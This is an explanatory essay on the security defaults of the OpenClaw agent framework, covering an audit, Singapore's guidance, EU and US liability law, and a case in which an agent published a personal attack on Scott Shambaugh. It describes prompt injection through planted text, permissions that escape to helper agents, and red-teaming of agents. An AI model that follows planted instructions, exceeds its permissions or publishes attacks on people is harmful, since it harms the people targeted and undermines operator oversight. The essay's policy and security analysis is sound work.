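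A staff of ten probably couldn't run a study as large as Anthropic's, but it could run a smaller one, especially since the University of Michigan has set up an institute for research on OpenClaw and similar agents.

OpenClaw also works with models from many companies, including some that follow planted instructions easily. Its developers can't count on a resistant model to make up for a loose setting, as a company that supplies both the framework and the model can. OpenClaw's defaults are looser than Codex's, even though this is a reason for them to be stricter.

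A company that controls the defaults can choose ones that favor its own models or reduce its costs, and outsiders may never learn why. Steinberger argues that OpenClaw became safer quickly because everyone could inspect the code and report problems. OpenClaw can also use a company's safeguards. An operator can run OpenAI's models through Codex inside OpenClaw and have Codex's reviewer check each action, but the operator has to set this up first.

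Complaints from users may push a community project toward looser settings. Steinberger told GitHub that balancing convenience with a safe enough default is "a hard game", and users did complain about tighter limits on the agent's workspace. Maintainers probably hear far more about agents that stopped working than about agents that quietly leaked a password, as one would expect from Saltzer and Schroeder's argument for strict defaults.

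### The Trail of Bits audit

In September 2026, OpenClaw's developers published the results of an audit that the security company Trail of Bits did as part of an OpenAI program for open-source software. In this program, engineers use OpenAI's models to search a project for flaws, check every finding themselves and help write the fixes, according to OpenAI's *Patch the Planet* (2026). Each project gets one engineer's full attention for a week, according to Trail of Bits' *From the maintainers*.

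The audit confirmed 24 vulnerabilities. Two were high severity, 16 medium and 6 low, and none was critical. These figures come from ClawBeat's *OpenClaw Completes Security Audit* (2026), an AI-written summary of the developers' own account. Versions 2026.8.1 (OpenClaw 2.0) and 2026.7.33 (a long-term support release) contain fixes for every finding that needed one.

Several causes kept recurring. The examples in the table are illustrations, not findings from the audit.

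| Recurring cause | What it could mean for the walking club |
|---|---|
| Permissions got lost when one request led to several steps | The secretary gives the agent read-only access, but a helper agent it starts can also write |
| The same thing had more than one internal name | A ban on posting to the members' group covers the group's name but not its ID number |
| The code checked one thing and then acted on another | The agent gets approval to send one file, and a different file goes out |
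| Long jobs kept permissions that the operator had withdrawn | The secretary revokes access to the mailbox, but an overnight job goes on reading it |

All four concern limits that the operator has set. The fixes make those limits more reliable but don't help an operator who hasn't set any.

OpenClaw did well compared with other projects in the program. By November, Trail of Bits had reported 2,055 issues in 72 codebases, and maintainers had accepted fixes for 472 (23%). Many of the other projects probably have no paid staff to review a fix.

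OpenAI ran the program that audited a project it helps fund and whose leader it employs. These ties matter little for the 24 flaws, because anyone can inspect the code and the fixes, but they could matter more for the choice of what to examine.

### What an audit of code leaves out

A vulnerability is a way to make software do something its developers didn't intend, and the OpenClaw security guidance describes running commands without prompts as intentional. Engineers in OpenAI's program check findings against each project's own description of its threats. This avoids wasting maintainers' time, but also means a default they chose on purpose would normally not count as a finding, however unwise it was.

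The release that fixed the 24 flaws therefore kept the same default for commands. Franzen (2026), in *OpenClaw 2.0 is here, ushering in the era of 'multiplayer' AI coding*, concluded that the new version responded to earlier worries about isolation by adding the capability, "but not necessarily by default". flyingpenguin's *OpenClaw is Cooked* (2026) more harshly criticizes earlier fixes for repairing hundreds of flaws without changing the defaults. The blog also reports that 63% of the OpenClaw installations reachable from the internet have no login. OpenClaw's documentation requires a login for remote connections, so those operators may be running old versions or have changed the settings.

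Settings may cause as much harm as bugs. CertiK's *OpenClaw Security Report* rates badly configured installations as a risk "often equal to or greater than" flaws in the code. CertiK sells security services, and its report counts operators' mistakes together with unchanged defaults. Still, an agent with full access to a computer can do damage even if its code has no bugs.

People can disagree even about what counts as the default. In February, 20 researchers attacked six OpenClaw agents for two weeks and described many failures in a paper called *Agents of Chaos*. Steinberger objected that they had switched off guardrails, given the agents administrator rights and broad access to commands, and used no sandbox, then presented the results as what ordinary users get. His objection is fair regarding the guardrails and administrator rights. But OpenClaw's sandbox was off by default then and still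 is, so testing without one matched an ordinary installation.

An audit of defaults would test an unmodified installation, then repeat the same jobs and attacks with the stricter settings that OpenClaw already offers. Comparing the damage and the number of unfinished jobs in each test would show how much harm the stricter settings prevent and how much useful work they block.

### Singapore's advice to users

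Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), which regulates the country's digital sector, published guidance on OpenClaw on 14 May 2026. IMDA's *Case Study* (2026) draws on the experience of two government agencies and of companies including Grab, Microsoft and Tencent. It describes OpenClaw's settings as "permissive by default" and warns that, without the sandbox, the agent can open even the passwords and keys that OpenClaw stores. IMDA also criticizes the default of keeping the agent's logs in a temporary folder that the computer empties at every restart. An operator who restarts the machine after a failure could erase the record of what happened.

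IMDA advises people to run OpenClaw on a separate device, give each agent a narrow job, and keep it away from financial transactions and sensitive personal data. It also recommends using code, not just prompt instructions, to require approval for irreversible actions. The agent shouldn't be able to change the kill switch, network limits or logs. Users should test these controls by asking for something forbidden. For example, they can tell the agent to "clean up the folder" and check that it pauses and shows a preview before deleting anything. In a default OpenClaw installation, only cautious behavior by the model would produce that pause.

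This advice is sound but has no legal force, and the walking club's secretary won't route the agent's traffic through a filtering server.

IMDA's most useful principle is that accepting the risks of a powerful agent should be "an intentional decision" and not the result of overlooked settings. A strict default would satisfy this principle because an operator would have to loosen it deliberately. An installer with no default would also satisfy it by asking each new user whether the agent should check with them before running commands, but this would add a question to a setup process that OpenClaw's developers have worked hard to shorten.

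### What the EU's Cyber Resilience Act requires

The European Union's Cyber Resilience Act, adopted in 2024, is the law that deals most directly with defaults. It requires manufacturers to supply software and connected devices "with a secure by default configuration" and to let users return a product to its original state. Both requirements apply from 11 December 2027, and manufacturers that break them face fines of up to €15 million or 2.5% of their worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

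Since 11 September 2026, the EU's Cyber Resilience Act has required manufacturers to warn the authorities within 24 hours of learning that attackers are exploiting a flaw in their product, and to send details within 72 hours. They must also report severe security incidents.

Open-source software falls under the act only if someone supplies it as part of a commercial activity. Accepting donations without intending to make a profit doesn't count as commercial. The act has a separate category, the "open-source software steward", for organizations that give lasting support to open-source software meant for commercial use. Stewards must have a written security policy, cooperate with the authorities and report exploited flaws in software they help develop. They don't have to meet the requirement for secure defaults, and they can't be fined.

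The table applies these rules to the frameworks. The second column is an interpretation, since no authority or court has ruled on these cases.

| Who supplies the software | Likely position under the act | Secure defaults | Reports of exploited flaws |
|---|---|---|---|
| A hobbyist with a free fork | Outside it | Not required | Not required |
| The OpenClaw Foundation | Steward | Not required | Probably from December 2027 |
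| A company selling a product built on OpenClaw | Manufacturer | From December 2027 | Since September 2026 |
| OpenAI, for Codex CLI | Manufacturer, because the tool supports a paid service | From December 2027 | Since September 2026 |

It is unclear when the foundation must start reporting, because the rule already in force refers to manufacturers and the article that extends it to stewards takes effect only when the rest of the act does.

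The law may still influence OpenClaw indirectly. A company that builds on it will have to check the free components it uses and ship its own product with secure settings. The company could ask the foundation to change the original, or it could change only its own copy, which is quicker but leaves home users with the current settings.

It's also unclear what "secure by default" means for an agent, because the duty depends on an assessment of the product's risks and expected use. A manufacturer could argue, as OpenClaw's developers do, that its assistant has one trusted operator. A regulator could reply that people can be expected to connect such an assistant to their email, which strangers can write to.

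### Laws written for model developers

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, applies to companies that train very large models with more than 10^26 computing operations. It is meant to prevent catastrophes, such as an incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes over $1 billion in damage. The OpenClaw Foundation trains no models, so the law doesn't apply to it. OpenAI and Anthropic have duties under the law as model developers, but it doesn't regulate whether their coding tools ask before deleting a folder.

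The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft in the US Congress, would go further. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Transformer, December 2026) describes it as making developers liable for their models' unintended actions against third parties. On that description, it too would not cover a framework author who trains no model. It could still affect defaults, because a company that had to pay for its model's accidents would have a reason to care which frameworks ran the model without approval prompts. The company might refuse to serve those frameworks or charge them more.

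Two other laws come closer. In civil cases, California's AB 316, also in force since January, bars defendants who developed, modified or used an AI system from arguing that the AI caused the alleged harm autonomously. This could apply to a framework's developers as well as its users, but it removes only one defense, and the injured person still has to prove their case.

The EU's new Product Liability Directive, which member states must put into national law by 9 December 2026, treats software as a product. People can claim for injury, damaged property or lost personal data without proving that the maker was careless, though they must show that the product was defective. The directive doesn't cover damage to reputation, and it excludes free software supplied outside a commercial activity. If an OpenClaw agent erased a family's photographs, the family would probably have no claim against the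 foundation under this law, but might have one against a company that sold them an assistant built on OpenClaw.

### Responsibility for one blog post

That last gap matters in the case of MJ Rathbun, the agent that published an attack on Scott Shambaugh while its operator stayed anonymous. The operator, the framework's maintainers, the model's developer and the post's host, GitHub, each had some control over what happened.

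The case against the operator is the strongest. This person set the agent up, told it not to ask and was the only one who could have read the post before it went up. GitHub's terms also make the person who sets up an automated account responsible for what it does. In the operator's favor, few people in February 2026 would have predicted an attack, and nobody ordered one if the operator's account is true. But anyone who lets an agent publish unsupervised accepts that it may publish something they didn't foresee.

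OpenClaw's maintainers supplied software that could publish without a check and a template that encouraged the agent to rewrite its own personality. They could have prevented the most harm for the least effort, since one changed default reaches every new user. OpenClaw's license disclaims liability, but Shambaugh never agreed to it. In the maintainers' defense, their template included cautions about public posts that this operator's file no longer had. Making volunteers pay for what strangers do with free software could drive them out, leaving the work to companies that can afford lawyers.

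A model wrote the post, and only its developer could have trained it to recognize a personal attack and refuse to write it. But the operator hasn't said which company's model it was. A model also can't easily distinguish an unfair attack from justified criticism when it has only one side of a dispute.

GitHub could remove the post and close the account. It can't read every page before publication, and US law generally protects hosts from liability for what their users post. A host that removed everything someone complained about would also take down a lot of fair criticism. GitHub's responsibility grows once it has received a complaint and had time to review it.

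Responsibility can reasonably be divided between operators and maintainers according to who chose the setting that led to the failure. An operator who removes a caution or tells an agent not to ask should answer for the result. If the walking club's agent leaks its settings folder because of a hidden sentence in a bus timetable, and the secretary never changed anything, the maintainers should answer for it because they chose the settings. For a non-profit with ten employees, that needn't mean paying damages. The maintainers could publish their reasons for each important default, test it on new installations, and list any loosened defaults at the top of the release notes.

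This division doesn't help when nobody can find the operator. In the United States, Shambaugh could sue an unnamed person and ask a court to order GitHub or a model provider to hand over the account details, but few volunteers would pay for that over a blog post. The maintainers were less at fault, but people may blame them because they are easier to identify.

A better answer is to make operators easier to trace. A framework could attach a code to everything its agents publish, and the model provider could match that code to a paying customer if a court ordered it to. An operator could change an open-source framework so that it no longer attaches the code, but could not delete the provider's billing records. If the operator runs an open-weight model at home, there are no such records, and the host of the published content may be the only one who can help the victim.
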